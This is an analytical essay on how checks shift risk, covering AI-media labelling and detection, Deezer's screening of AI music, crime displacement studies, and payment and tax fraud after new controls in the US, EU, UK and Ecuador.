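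| | What a positive result shows | What often defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record (C2PA) | A known signer vouched for this exact file | A screenshot, or a platform that discards metadata |
| Watermark | The file probably passed through a particular company's tool | Heavy editing, or a tool that adds no watermark |
| Statistical detector | The file resembles known AI-made files | Re-encoding, or an unfamiliar generator |

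A negative result from any of these methods means little. An image with no record or watermark may be a genuine photograph from an old camera, the output of an unmarked model, or an image that lost them through repeated copying. OpenAI is testing a public tool that checks whether its own products made an image, but a negative result doesn't rule out other companies' products.

Plain text is harder to trace than images because copying and pasting it removes any signed record of its origin. A model's output can carry a statistical watermark in its word choices, but rewriting a paragraph weakens the pattern, and a short reply may contain too few words to show it.

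### How many AI-made posts carry a label

Platforms could read signed records and watermarks at upload and show viewers a label. In October 2025 the Washington Post tested whether they do, using a fake video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which attached a C2PA record. In *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps. Only one told users it wasn't real*, the newspaper reported that only YouTube gave any indication that the video was fake, in the video's description.

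Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, ran a larger test than this one-video trial the same autumn, using 516 posts of AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It reported in *Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering* (2025) that the platforms correctly labelled 30% of them. Both tests are more than a year old, and platforms may do better now. But the method was sound, because the testers knew every post was AI-made and could see exactly which ones the platforms missed.

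Researchers who study other people's posts have a harder task. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising in the United States, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. Fortune reported that month that more than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI. The videos ranged from substitutes for stock footage to deepfakes, including one of a Texas Senate candidate delivering an invented monologue.

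The true share without disclosure could well be higher. A notice makes a video easy to recognise as AI-made, but researchers have to spot the others themselves, and they are most likely to miss the convincing fakes. The figure also measures whether the people behind the videos disclosed using AI, not whether a platform detected it.

Some of these omissions mislead no one. A generated shot of a wheat field behind a slogan has roughly the same effect as a purchased photograph, whereas words that a candidate never spoke can change what voters believe about that candidate. A platform that wanted to limit its checks could reasonably concentrate on videos that show identifiable people. However, if only some generated videos are labelled, viewers may assume that unlabelled ones are real.

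### Why Deezer screens every upload

Deezer, a music streaming service, tests every track it receives for signs of AI. As of October 2026, nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks arrive each day, and on peak days they make up more than half of all uploads, according to the company's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. They account for only 1% to 3% of streams.

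AI-generated music proved surprisingly easy to detect. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin of Deezer trained a detector that was right 99.8% of the time on their test data. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), they warned that altered audio and unfamiliar generators could still cause errors despite this score. Once a detector exists, running it on another song takes a little computing and no human attention.

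It also helps that AI-made tracks are so common. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-made items and wrongly flags 1% of human-made ones. The table applies it to 180,000 music uploads, of which half are AI-made, and to 180,000 videos, of which one in a thousand is. (All these numbers are invented, except that the share for music is close to Deezer's.)

| | Music | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made items | 90,000 | 180 |
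| AI-made items flagged | 85,500 | 171 |
| Human-made items wrongly flagged | 900 | 1,798 |
| Share of flags that are right | 99% | 9% |

The music service could act on the flags automatically, although the detector would wrongly flag 900 human musicians a day. The video platform could run the same detector at the same price, but more than nine in ten flags would be wrong, so someone would have to review them before the platform labelled anything.

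Political videos are difficult to check for other reasons. A song from an AI generator is usually entirely artificial, while a campaign video may combine real footage, a generated background and a cloned voice. Deezer receives music as files sent for distribution, but a political clip may reach a platform as a screen recording of a compressed copy, with no provenance record and only faint statistical traces of AI generation. Detectors also can't determine whether a generated background is misleading.

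Deezer also has more to lose than a platform that shows political deepfakes. In 2025 up to 85% of the streams of AI-made tracks were fraudulent, typically generated by programs that play songs repeatedly to collect royalties. Streaming services generally divide royalties by number of plays, so fake plays take money from other musicians, who then complain to the service. When a deepfake deceives voters, the candidate and the public bear most of the harm, and the platform may even have been paid by the campaign to show it.

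## When risk moves and when it stays put

Now that Deezer screens every upload, royalty fraudsters might take their AI-made tracks to streaming services that don't. Or they might stay away, and those services would be no worse off. Either way, the unscreened services would account for a larger share of the fraud, and people might say that the risk had "migrated" to them, though that word can mean three different things.

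Suppose a software company has a senior engineer read every change to its payment code but lets changes to internal scripts through unread. *Remaining risk* is the expected loss left after checking when nobody has changed their behaviour. In this case, the scripts have as many bugs as before. *Drift* means that honest producers shift effort towards work that somebody will check, so programmers take more care over the payment code and rush the scripts. *Displacement* means that people who intend harm move to a less checked place, method or target. For example, an attacker who can't get malicious code past the senior engineer hides it in a script instead.

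### Telling them apart in data

Remaining risk raises the unchecked channel's share of the losses, while drift and displacement also increase the amount lost through that channel. The table continues the example of 10,000 daily outputs and adds an invented case in which losses on the unflagged outputs grow by half.

| Expected loss per day, in dollars | No checks | Checks, nobody reacts | Checks, and unflagged losses grow |
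|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged outputs | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Unflagged outputs | 38,000 | 38,000 | 57,000 |
| Total | 138,000 | 58,000 | 77,000 |
| Unflagged share | 28% | 66% | 74% |

As before, the share more than doubles even if nobody reacts, but the last two columns are easy to tell apart by their absolute loss. The checks were worth having even when some of the risk moved, since the total loss still fell by 61,000 dollars.

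An absolute rise can have other causes, though. If the company releases twice as many outputs, its losses will double without anyone behaving differently, so it should compare losses per output. A new version of the model may also make more errors everywhere. To rule that out, the company needs to compare against a similar channel that the new checks could not have affected, such as the same product in another country.

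Drift and displacement produce different patterns. Drift adds ordinary slips by people who also do checked work. With displacement, attempts on the flagged channel fall, including those that checks would have stopped, and similar attempts soon appear elsewhere. A company that records only successful attacks can't tell whether attackers have left the flagged channel or keep failing there, because successes fall in both cases.

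### Why honest people drift

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and more on the basic skills tested.

In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. A bonus for the measured task makes the worker do more of it. The worker is then more tired, so any further effort costs more, and the worker cuts back on the task that earns no bonus. If the measurement is precise, the best bonus for a little more effort on the measured task is

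*a* = *B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and *k* is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose *B*₁ is 10 and *B*₂ is 12. If *k* is 0.5, the best bonus is 4, well below the 10 that the extra measured effort is worth. If *k* is 1, the formula gives −2, so the employer does best to pay no bonus. Noisy measurement lowers the bonus further when workers dislike risk.

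Home renovation is a more extreme case. A customer can easily see whether a builder finishes on time, but can't measure attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract pays a fixed fee, because any bonus for speed would lead the builder to put all their effort into finishing quickly. This assumes that the builder will do some careful work without a bonus, and that an hour of either task is equally tiring.

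A check can act like a bonus, because it makes people more likely to face consequences for mistakes in one kind of work. Tougher penalties for bugs in payment code should therefore lead to better payment code and, if programmers are short of time, worse scripts. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. Programmers who wrote only scripts would then not neglect them to work on payment code.

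But when doing one task makes the other easier, *k* is negative, and rewarding the measured task improves both. A programmer who learns to write good tests for payment code may well start testing scripts too.

This is all theory, and the paper's evidence concerns how firms set pay. For example, fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. The proposed explanation is that franchisees also own the long-term value of the business, so a strong reward for sales is less likely to make them neglect it. The pattern fits the theory, but nobody measured how much effort moved between tasks. An AI model doesn't get tired, so the argument applies mainly to the people who direct it and decide which of its faults to fix.

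### What an attacker stands to gain

An attacker's expected payoff from one attempt is

value × (1 − coverage × detection rate) − cost of the attempt

Suppose a flagged target is worth 10,000 dollars, and the company checks everything there and catches 80% of attacks. Before costs, an attempt earns the attacker 10,000 × 0.2 = 2,000 dollars on average. An attempt on an unflagged, unchecked target worth 200 dollars earns 200. The attacker stays with the flagged target unless an attempt there costs at least 1,800 dollars more. If attempts cost the same, the small target is the better choice only when the checks catch more than 98% of attacks.

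In the formula, an attacker who gets caught loses only the prize. If getting caught costs a further 2,250 dollars, the average penalty on the flagged target is 0.8 × 2,250 = 1,800 dollars, and the advantage disappears. An employee who would lose a job faces a far larger penalty, while a stranger with a disposable account may lose only the few dollars it took to set up.

Displacement is much more likely when a checked and an unchecked target are worth about the same. If both are worth 10,000 dollars, the unchecked one pays 8,000 dollars more per attempt. The relevant value is the value to the attacker, which the company's label may not reflect. xz Utils offered a way into the servers that OpenSSH protects, though few people would have flagged it as valuable.

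### When attempts become cheap

Automation can make small targets profitable to scam. As an invented example, suppose a scam aimed at a 200-dollar target works one time in ten, so an unchecked attempt earns 20 dollars on average. If each attempt takes 25 dollars' worth of somebody's time, the scam loses money. If software cuts the cost to 50 cents, each attempt makes an average profit of 19.50 dollars, and a thousand attempts make about 19,500 dollars. Checks would have to stop 97.5% of the attempts to make the automated scam unprofitable.

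The small targets became profitable because attempts got cheaper, so losses there would have grown even if the company had never checked anything. Attackers with cheap software can go after both small and large targets. A company that saw its unflagged losses rise could easily mistake the increase for displacement.

The weakness of cheap attempts is that they tend to resemble each other. Say the company checks a random 5% of the small items and catches 80% of the scams among them, so each attempt has a 4% chance of getting caught. If one discovery lets the company block every attempt of the same kind, the scam will last about 25 attempts on average and make about 470 dollars. The attacker should give up if starting again with new accounts and new wording costs more than that, but if it costs ten dollars, the random checks will hardly matter.

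### What it takes to move

Displacement depends partly on how much effort or money attackers need to start again. They also need a usable substitute, skills that transfer to it, and some knowledge of where the checks are. Research on street crime has examples of each.

When banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell with no sign that offenders had moved to bank robbery, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*. Robbing a bank was probably not a realistic substitute for people who had been robbing cash machine customers. Offenders' choices are also limited by their skills, since they mostly learn their methods from people around them. Career criminals are more willing than opportunists to learn new ones.

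Even determined offenders need time to scout new places, and there is less crime in the meantime. Some offenders stop altogether. After police and street closures disrupted a prostitution market in London, many of the women gave up the trade because it was no longer an easy way to make money.

Offenders also often overestimate how far a new measure extends. When a project in Kirkholt, an English public housing estate, gave some houses extra protection against burglary, burglaries fell across the whole estate, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Criminologists call this a *diffusion of benefits*. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, attribute it to offenders' uncertainty about where the risk has increased and their exaggerated belief that crime is no longer worth the effort.

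### How often crime moves

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) provides the best-known evidence that displacement is not inevitable. It reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made crime harder or riskier in particular situations. Many evaluations looked for several kinds of movement, which gave 572 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%. In 13 studies with enough data to compare the amounts, the crime that moved to other places was on average smaller than the reduction the project achieved.

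The overall tie hides a difference between types of movement.

| Offenders could switch to another… | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion was more common than displacement only for places, which account for almost half of the observations. For the other four types combined, displacement appeared in 28% of observations and diffusion in 17%. These four types are probably more relevant to online attackers, who can change their target or method without changing location. Their results are less reassuring than the headline result.

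The percentages are a rough guide. They show how often movement appeared but not how large it was. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation had evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is a fairly loose standard. An evaluation can also miss displacement if offenders go somewhere that keeps no records or turn to crimes that are hard to detect. The Center gives internet fraud as an example.

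A later review, *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), combined 65 studies of *hot spots policing*, in which police concentrate on the few streets or corners with the most crime. Twenty-seven of the studies were randomised. Crime fell at the hot spots, though the average effect was small. Of the 40 tests that also measured crime in the surrounding area, 29 leaned towards a decrease there (diffusion) and 11 towards an increase (displacement). The displacement was statistically significant in only one of the 11, a trial of foot patrols in Philadelphia.

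### Bogotá's extra patrols

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a much larger experiment in Bogotá, reported in *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019). In 2016 the city and the researchers selected 1,919 streets with security problems, each a stretch between two intersections, and randomly assigned 756 of them to extra patrols. For eight months, police spent 77 minutes a day there on top of the usual 92. The city also assigned 201 streets to better lighting and rubbish collection, including 75 of those assigned to extra patrols. The researchers then tracked reported crime on 77,848 other streets within 250 metres.

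They estimate that the programme prevented about 101 crimes on the treated streets and added about 914 nearby, a net increase of 813, or 2% of the city's reported crime. None of these totals is precise, and the 95% confidence interval for the net change runs from 914 fewer crimes to 1,926 more. The programme may therefore not have increased crime, but it almost certainly didn't cause a large fall. The journal version, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), rules out a total reduction of more than 2%.

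Property crime and violent crime seem to have responded differently. Property crimes rose by an estimated 990 across the city, while violent crimes fell by an estimated 177. Neither change is statistically significant alone, and the evidence that they differ is suggestive (*p* = 0.07). The difference makes sense because a thief who sees a patrol still wants money and can try the next street, whereas a drunken fight that police interrupt may never resume. Most attacks on payments and much of the abuse of AI systems resemble theft in that the motive remains after an attempt is blocked.

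The 75 streets that got both patrols and city services did much better, with reported crime falling by 57% in the 2019 paper and by 45.6% in the published one, according to CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a summary of the study. This suggests combining measures may work better than spreading them out, but 75 streets is a small sample, and the 2019 result weakened when the researchers changed their statistical method.

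The two camps criticise each other's evidence. Blattman and colleagues point out that the typical hot spots study has fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. J-PAL's *Improving Security through Concentrated Policing in Bogotá, Colombia* adds that earlier studies mostly looked only about 150 metres from the hot spots. In Bogotá, the extra patrols added roughly one crime for every 59 nearby streets over eight months. A small study could not detect a change that small, but across 52,000 streets it adds up to almost 900 crimes.

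Braga and colleagues object that many of the experimental streets in Bogotá were next to each other, so patrols on one could have affected crime on a supposedly untreated neighbour. They also say the study's crime categories mixed violent and property offences. The estimated effect of patrols on nearby crime does depend on the method, and its sign reversed when the researchers counted how many treated streets were close by instead of only whether any were.

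These findings can be reconciled. The review is good evidence that policing a hot spot rarely increases crime much on the next block, but it can't rule out a small increase spread over thousands of places, which may have happened in Bogotá.

Checks can be worth having even when offenders dodge them. Blattman and colleagues mention a randomised trial in Rajasthan, India, in which drunk drivers took other routes to avoid police checkpoints. Night-time accidents still fell by 17% and deaths by 25%, according to Braga and colleagues' summary of the trial.

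### From streets to software

Distance does much to prevent the displacement of street crime to other places. Offenders prefer places they know, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects displacement to become less likely further from the original location. Drug dealers also keep outsiders off their territory. Online, another website is as easy to reach as the first, and an attacker can buy or copy a tool without learning the skill behind it.

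People online probably also learn more quickly where the checks are. A burglar who tests whether a house has an alarm risks arrest, but someone with a few disposable accounts can send a hundred small payments or posts and see which ones get through. Random checks make such probing less useful, because an item that got through today may not get through tomorrow. Blattman and colleagues similarly suggest that police change the hot spots from month to month.

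The extra patrols in Bogotá did not lead to more arrests, so the thieves remained free to steal elsewhere. Similarly, a company that blocks an attack by rejecting a payment or deleting an account usually leaves the attacker free to try elsewhere.

Some online attacks are still hard to move to another target. Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the trust of the xz project, and most of that effort would have been useless anywhere else. If a reviewer had caught the backdoor early, the attacker would have needed another neglected library, a new identity and perhaps two more years. When an attack depends on trust or a verified identity, a check that exposes the attacker destroys that trust or identity, which is hard to replace.

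Researchers who look for displacement online also have to work out beforehand which substitutes offer a similar reward for similar skills, because they have no 250-metre ring to search. A card fraudster might find a different way to use the same stolen card number, and someone whose posts keep disappearing might move to a smaller platform.

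## What fraud screening shows

Banks, card networks and tax authorities keep better records of cheating than most organisations do. They know how much money went through each route, how much was stolen and often how. When they add a check to one route, researchers can see whether fraud moved to the others.

### Chip cards in the United States

The magnetic stripe on a bank card holds the same data for every payment, so a criminal who copies the stripe has a working duplicate. A chip creates a new code for each payment, so a copied code is useless. US card networks pushed shops to install chip terminals by changing who paid for fraud. Before 1 October 2015, the bank that issued a chip card bore the loss when somebody paid in a shop with a counterfeit of it. From that date, the shop bore the loss if it could not read chips. Petrol stations had until October 2020. Chip payments rose from under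 5% of in-person debit and credit card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022.

A website can't read a card's chip, so chips left online purchases exposed. In many countries that adopted chips in the 2000s, online card fraud jumped right afterwards. In *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, Hayashi (2025) found no such jump in data on US debit cards. On the networks run by Visa, Mastercard and Discover, online fraud rose from 14.3 cents per 100 dollars spent in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, and then by less than 2 cents more by 2017. The rate grew faster in the two years before the 2015 change than in the two years after it.

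The amount stolen online grew much more than the fraud rate did. The briefing's figures imply that online fraud on these networks' debit cards rose from about $520 million in 2011 to more than $3 billion in 2021. Most of that increase came from online spending on the cards, which grew fivefold, from $360 billion to $1.8 trillion, so someone who looked only at the fraud totals could easily have blamed the chips by mistake.

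Hayashi, who studies payments at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, suggests that the United States benefited from introducing chip cards late. When other countries introduced them, online shopping was small and few firms had invested in tools for spotting online fraud. By 2015, American banks, shops and card networks already had several such tools. Online fraud rates in France and Australia were falling but stayed above 20 basis points until about 2020, higher than the American rate.

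Criminals also had little reason to move away from in-person fraud, because it remained easy. A companion briefing from the Kansas City Fed distinguishes the big networks from smaller ones, such as STAR and NYCE, that grew out of cash machine networks and traditionally require a PIN.

| In-person debit card fraud, in basis points | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 9.0 | 9.1 |
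| Counterfeit cards, smaller networks | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Lost or stolen cards, Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Lost or stolen cards, smaller networks | 1.1 | about 1.6 |

On the big networks, counterfeit fraud fell to 6.6 basis points in 2017 and then rose back to where it started. Part of the reason may be *fallback*. When a terminal can't read a chip, it may accept the magnetic stripe instead, so that honest customers with broken chips aren't turned away. Criminals can copy stripes with devices hidden in petrol pumps or cash machines, then make fake cards with deliberately damaged chips. Counterfeit fraud in France and Australia was around 0.1 basis points in 2021, so it doesn't have to be this common.

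Chips don't stop thieves from using stolen cards, because a chip shows that the card is genuine, not that the person holding it is the owner. Many countries therefore introduced PINs along with chips. The big American networks asked for a signature instead, and in 2018 they stopped asking for that. After that, little prevented losses from lost and stolen cards from rising on those networks, whereas on the smaller networks, which use PINs, these losses were flat from 2017 to 2021. The comparison probably overstates the PIN's effect somewhat, because many American debit cards work on both kinds of network, so a thief who doesn't know the PIN can choose a payment that doesn't need one.

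By 2021, counterfeit and stolen-card fraud were both up. If criminals had switched from counterfeiting to using stolen cards, counterfeit fraud should have stayed down. It seems more likely that neither method had been properly blocked.

Newer figures complicate this. According to Hayashi's *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (2026), in-person fraud on the big networks fell between 2021 and 2023 while online fraud kept rising. Displacement would produce that pattern, eight years late. But online fraud had been creeping up for a decade anyway, and on the smaller networks both rates rose. Fraud with lost or stolen cards also kept growing on both kinds of network, according to Orrick's *Kansas City Fed reports shifts in debit card fraud trends* (2026), so the PIN networks no longer look immune. (Some of them now let customers make small payments without a PIN.)

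### Europe's extra identity check

Since 2020, EU rules have required *strong customer authentication* for most electronic payments. Customers must prove who they are in two independent ways, for example with a password and a fingerprint. The rules apply across the European Economic Area (EEA), made up of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. They don't bind the banks of shops outside the EEA, and payments to those shops often go through without the check.

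The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, uses data from banks across the European Economic Area. In 2024, fraud on European cards was 17 times as high per euro spent when the recipient was outside the area as for domestic payments. The two authorities take this as a sign that the check works.

Strong authentication probably does work, but the number 17 does not measure how well, because it compares payments in different places, not payments with and without the check. Payments to recipients outside the EEA had much higher fraud rates even when the customer went through strong authentication. Payments between EEA countries were also riskier than domestic ones, although the same rules cover both. Foreign payments are riskier for other reasons too, including, according to the authorities, poor cooperation between banks in different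 countries.

Comparing payments within the same area gives a much smaller gap. Card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it inside the EEA, and three times the rate outside. Even these ratios don't isolate the effect of authentication, because banks choose which payments to check. For ordinary bank transfers, the checked payments had the higher fraud rate, because banks skip the check for transfers between a customer's own accounts and for some secure corporate systems, where fraud is already rare.

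These ratios also can't show whether fraud moved outside the EEA. If the check stopped half of the fraud inside the EEA and the criminals gave up, the ratio of the fraud rate outside to the rate inside would double. It would more than double if they used their stolen card numbers at shops outside the EEA instead. Distinguishing the two cases would require the fraud rate outside the EEA from before 2020, but data covering all the countries only begin in 2022.

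### Do fraudsters seek out the exemptions?

Banks may skip strong authentication for some payments inside the EEA, such as very small ones or ones their own software classifies as low-risk. In a press release about the report, the EBA (2025) says new types of fraud often target such exemptions. The table shows fraud as a share of online and other remote card spending, by the reason for skipping strong authentication.

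| Reason for skipping the check | First half of 2022 | Second half of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Small payment | 0.12% | 0.11% |
| Bank's risk analysis | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Repeated payment | 0.08% | 0.13% |
| Shop charges the card under an earlier agreement | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Payee on the customer's trusted list | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| Secure corporate system | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Other, including some payments outside the EEA | 0.14% | 0.16% |

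Most of these rates are well above 0.033%, the average for all card payments in 2024, and the EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters may be targeting the exemptions. But that average mostly reflects payments in shops, where fraud is rare. The average for remote card payments was 0.091%. The rate for small payments is only slightly higher than that, and the rate for payments exempted by risk analysis is slightly lower. Rates also should have risen if fraudsters were moving into the exemptions during these years, but they generally didn't. Repeated payments are the main exception.

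The evidence doesn't fully rule out that the exemptions attract fraud, because fraudsters could have moved to exempt payments before 2022. A bank's risk analysis is also supposed to pick out the safest payments, so it is disappointing that the payments it exempts have a fraud rate close to the average. Either the software is not very selective, or criminals have learned which payments it rates as safe.

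The clearest growth was in fraud that no identity check can stop, because the real customer makes the payment. A criminal might pose as the bank's security department and persuade the customer to move their savings to a "safe" account. Such deception accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024, while the total grew by 24% to €2.5 billion. Losses to deception therefore rose by about €540 million in a year. All other transfer fraud fell by only about €60 million, so most of the growth cannot have come from criminals who gave up other kinds of transfer fraud that year. Those responsible may have switched from card fraud or been new to fraud.

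### British transfers and the name on the account

Confirmation of Payee, which Britain's largest banks introduced in 2020, is designed to catch one kind of deception. It compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. Suppose someone buying a house gets an email, apparently from their solicitor, with new bank details for the deposit. The account belongs to somebody else, so when the customer enters the solicitor's name, the bank warns them before the money leaves.

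Now suppose the customer wants to invest in a company called Northfield Gold, and the criminals have opened an account in that name. The names match and the payment goes through. The check shows whether the customer is paying the intended person, but not whether that person is honest. Even when the names don't match, the check only produces a warning, so criminals can try to talk a frightened customer into ignoring it.

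UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) divides scams in almost the same way. In *redirection* scams, the victim means to pay someone genuine, but the money goes to a criminal. In *malicious payee* scams, the victim pays the intended recipient, who turns out to be a fraudster. These include fake investments, goods that never arrive, and invented romances. The table shows the total losses from the four types of scam in each group.

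| Losses, in £ million | Redirection | Malicious payee | Redirection's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 220 | 200 | 52% |
| 2021 | 284 | 299 | 49% |
| 2022 | 241 | 245 | 50% |
| 2023 | 198 | 262 | 43% |
| 2024 | 160 | 324 | 33% |
| 2025 | 139 | 437 | 24% |

Between 2021 and 2025, losses from redirection scams fell by £145 million and losses from malicious payee scams rose by £138 million. Displacement would explain why these amounts are so similar, but it fits the years in between less well. From 2021 to 2023, losses from both groups fell, by £123 million in total. From 2023 to 2025, malicious payee losses rose by £176 million, three times as much as redirection losses fell. Criminals leaving redirection might explain some of that increase, but not all of it.

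A reporting lag makes the timing less certain, though. UK Finance counts a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, and victims of fake investments and romances may take years to realise what has happened. Many of the cases logged in 2025 probably began earlier, perhaps while redirection scams were falling fastest. The lag matters less for purchase scams, since people soon notice when a parcel doesn't come. Losses from purchase scams rose every year after 2020, from £51 million to £118 million, which suggests steady growth rather than a sudden influx.

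More victims may also be reporting these scams. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most people who fall for them, and someone who lost £200 on a fake concert ticket has more reason to tell the bank if they expect to get the money back.

Confirmation of Payee doesn't account for all of the fall in redirection either. The steepest drop was in scams by people posing as police or bank staff, from £137 million in 2021 to £55 million in 2025. UK Finance attributes this largely to advertising campaigns and warnings customers see while making a payment.

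UK Finance, the banks' trade body, has an interest in how people interpret these numbers. It argues that banks have done their part and that technology companies, on whose platforms many scams begin with an advert or a fake profile, should share the cost. By its count, 66% of cases start online, but those cases account for only 32% of the money lost. The count also relies on victims' own accounts of where the scam began, which nobody checks. The loss figures are more reliable because they come from the banks' records and are checked several times before publication.

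Some scams may have shifted to international payments, because the reimbursement rules cover only payments to UK accounts and so give banks a stronger reason to stop scams on those. Losses through international payments rose from £26 million in 2023 to £50 million in 2024 and £70 million in 2025. However, most of the 2024 increase came before the rules took effect, and losses through ordinary domestic transfers also grew in 2025.

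### More thefts of less money

Online card fraud in Britain has also shifted towards smaller but more frequent cases. Between 2016 and 2025, the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132, while the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million. Total losses hardly changed, going from £432 million to £424 million. Criminals may now be making smaller purchases with more stolen card numbers.

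UK Finance attributes the smaller losses to strong authentication and one-time codes. Criminals now often trick customers into reading out the code, then use it for a single purchase or to add the card to a digital wallet on their own phone. That takes effort, and the bank may block the card soon afterwards.

The timing suggests that something else also lowered the average. By 2021 it had already fallen to £170, about three-quarters of its total fall, but British regulators only began enforcing strong authentication for online shopping in March 2022. Some banks had introduced it earlier, but software that spots unusual spending probably helped too. Small payments also attract less attention and are more often exempt from the check. Automated attempts, which cost less, may also have made small thefts worthwhile.

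This is only partly an improvement for cardholders. Banks refund almost all of these losses, but more than twice as many cards now need cancelling and replacing each year. A bank that judged its checks only by the average loss would miss that increase.

### Tax returns in Ecuador

In all these cases, researchers see only totals and have to guess whether the same people are behind them. A study of company tax returns in Ecuador avoids that problem because each firm reports both a number the tax authority could check and one it couldn't.

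A firm pays tax on its profit, which is revenue minus costs. The tax authority could check revenue against information from third parties, such as the firm's business customers. It wrote to firms that had declared less than these records showed and asked them to correct old returns. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, compared the returns before and after correction. Firms that filed corrections raised declared revenue, and if the letter had named the missing amount, they raised it by that amount. They also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue.

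Suppose a firm had hidden $100,000 of sales. At a tax rate of 25%, declaring them should have added $25,000 to its tax bill. But if it declared another $96,000 of costs at the same time, its taxable profit rose by only $4,000 and its tax by only $1,000, even though the check on revenue had worked almost perfectly.

Carrillo and colleagues reasonably conclude that firms shifted their misreporting to a line that was harder to verify. Some of the extra costs could be real, since a business that sells goods off the books may also buy materials off the books. Even an offset of 96 cents is not absurd, because the Spanish firms near the €6 million threshold declared costs of about 95 cents for every euro of revenue. But a firm that hides sales normally has every reason to declare all of its costs, since they lower its tax. It is hard to see why so many firms would have left out such large expenses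 until the authority found their missing revenue.

The Delaware lawyer who corrected only the quotations that had been challenged did something similar.

### Who pays after a check arrives

A new check can change who bears fraud losses as well as how much fraud there is. On the big American networks, in-person debit fraud rose from 10.1 basis points in 2017 to 14.9 in 2021. Banks' loss rate was lower in 2021 than before the chip rules, while shops' rate was higher. In 2021, shops bore 7.9 basis points, banks 4.3 and cardholders 2.5, according to the Kansas City Fed.

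This helps explain why cards still didn't require a PIN. The networks and banks decide whether to require one, and a shop can't introduce PINs by itself. The networks and banks could most easily have fixed the problem, but they were paying for less than a third of the fraud. Under the cost rule, their liability was too low for the check to look worthwhile, although banks may also have worried that customers would dislike having to remember a PIN.

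On the big American card networks, shops usually pay for online fraud, unless the customer has gone through an extra identity check called 3D Secure, in which case the bank pays. This gives shops a reason to use 3D Secure, but adoption has been limited in the United States, perhaps because every extra step at the checkout loses some customers. From 2011 to 2021, banks' losses from online fraud stayed at around 4 basis points, while shops' losses rose from 10.0 to 13.4.

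*Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants*, a summary of Federal Reserve data by the Merchants Payments Coalition, a lobby group, reports that shops bore 49.9% of all debit card fraud losses in 2023, up from 46.9% in 2021. The banks' share fell from 33.4% to 28.3%. That leaves about 22% for cardholders, which is surprisingly high because US law limits their loss to $50 if they report a missing card within two business days of noticing, and to $500 in many other cases. Hayashi wonders whether banks have become stricter about refunds or customers slower to report, but the cause is unknown.

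European customers bear even more of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers. In 2024 they bore about 85% of the €2.2 billion lost, compared with 38% of losses from card fraud. (The €2.5 billion given earlier is the value of the fraudulent transfers, some of which banks recovered.)

Part of the difference comes from how the rules assign liability. A bank that uses an exemption from strong authentication is liable if the payment turns out to be unauthorised. But if the customer completes strong authentication, the bank may argue that the customer authorised the payment and must bear the loss, even if a criminal was coaching them on the phone. The EBA and ECB suspect that this reasoning explains some of the 85%. The rules therefore give banks much more reason to authenticate customers than to ask whether an authenticated customer is being deceived.

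Britain has moved the liability the other way. Victims of scams in which they made the payment themselves got back 42% of the money in 2020 and 61% in 2025, counting both refunds and recovered funds. For payments covered by the new rules, the share was 88% in the first year. Losses still rose by 19% in 2025, though they might have risen further without the rules, and victims now have more reason to report scams. But banks can only stop a scam at the moment of payment, and by then the victim of a fake romance may have trusted the criminal for months.

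### What made fraud move

Fraud shifted most completely in Ecuador, where switching methods was easiest. The same accountant could report higher costs on the same form, needed no new skills, and saved as much tax per dollar. Switching was a little harder in the countries that adopted chip cards early. Criminals who had been making counterfeit cards had to learn to use card numbers online, but websites had few defences and the potential gain was similar.

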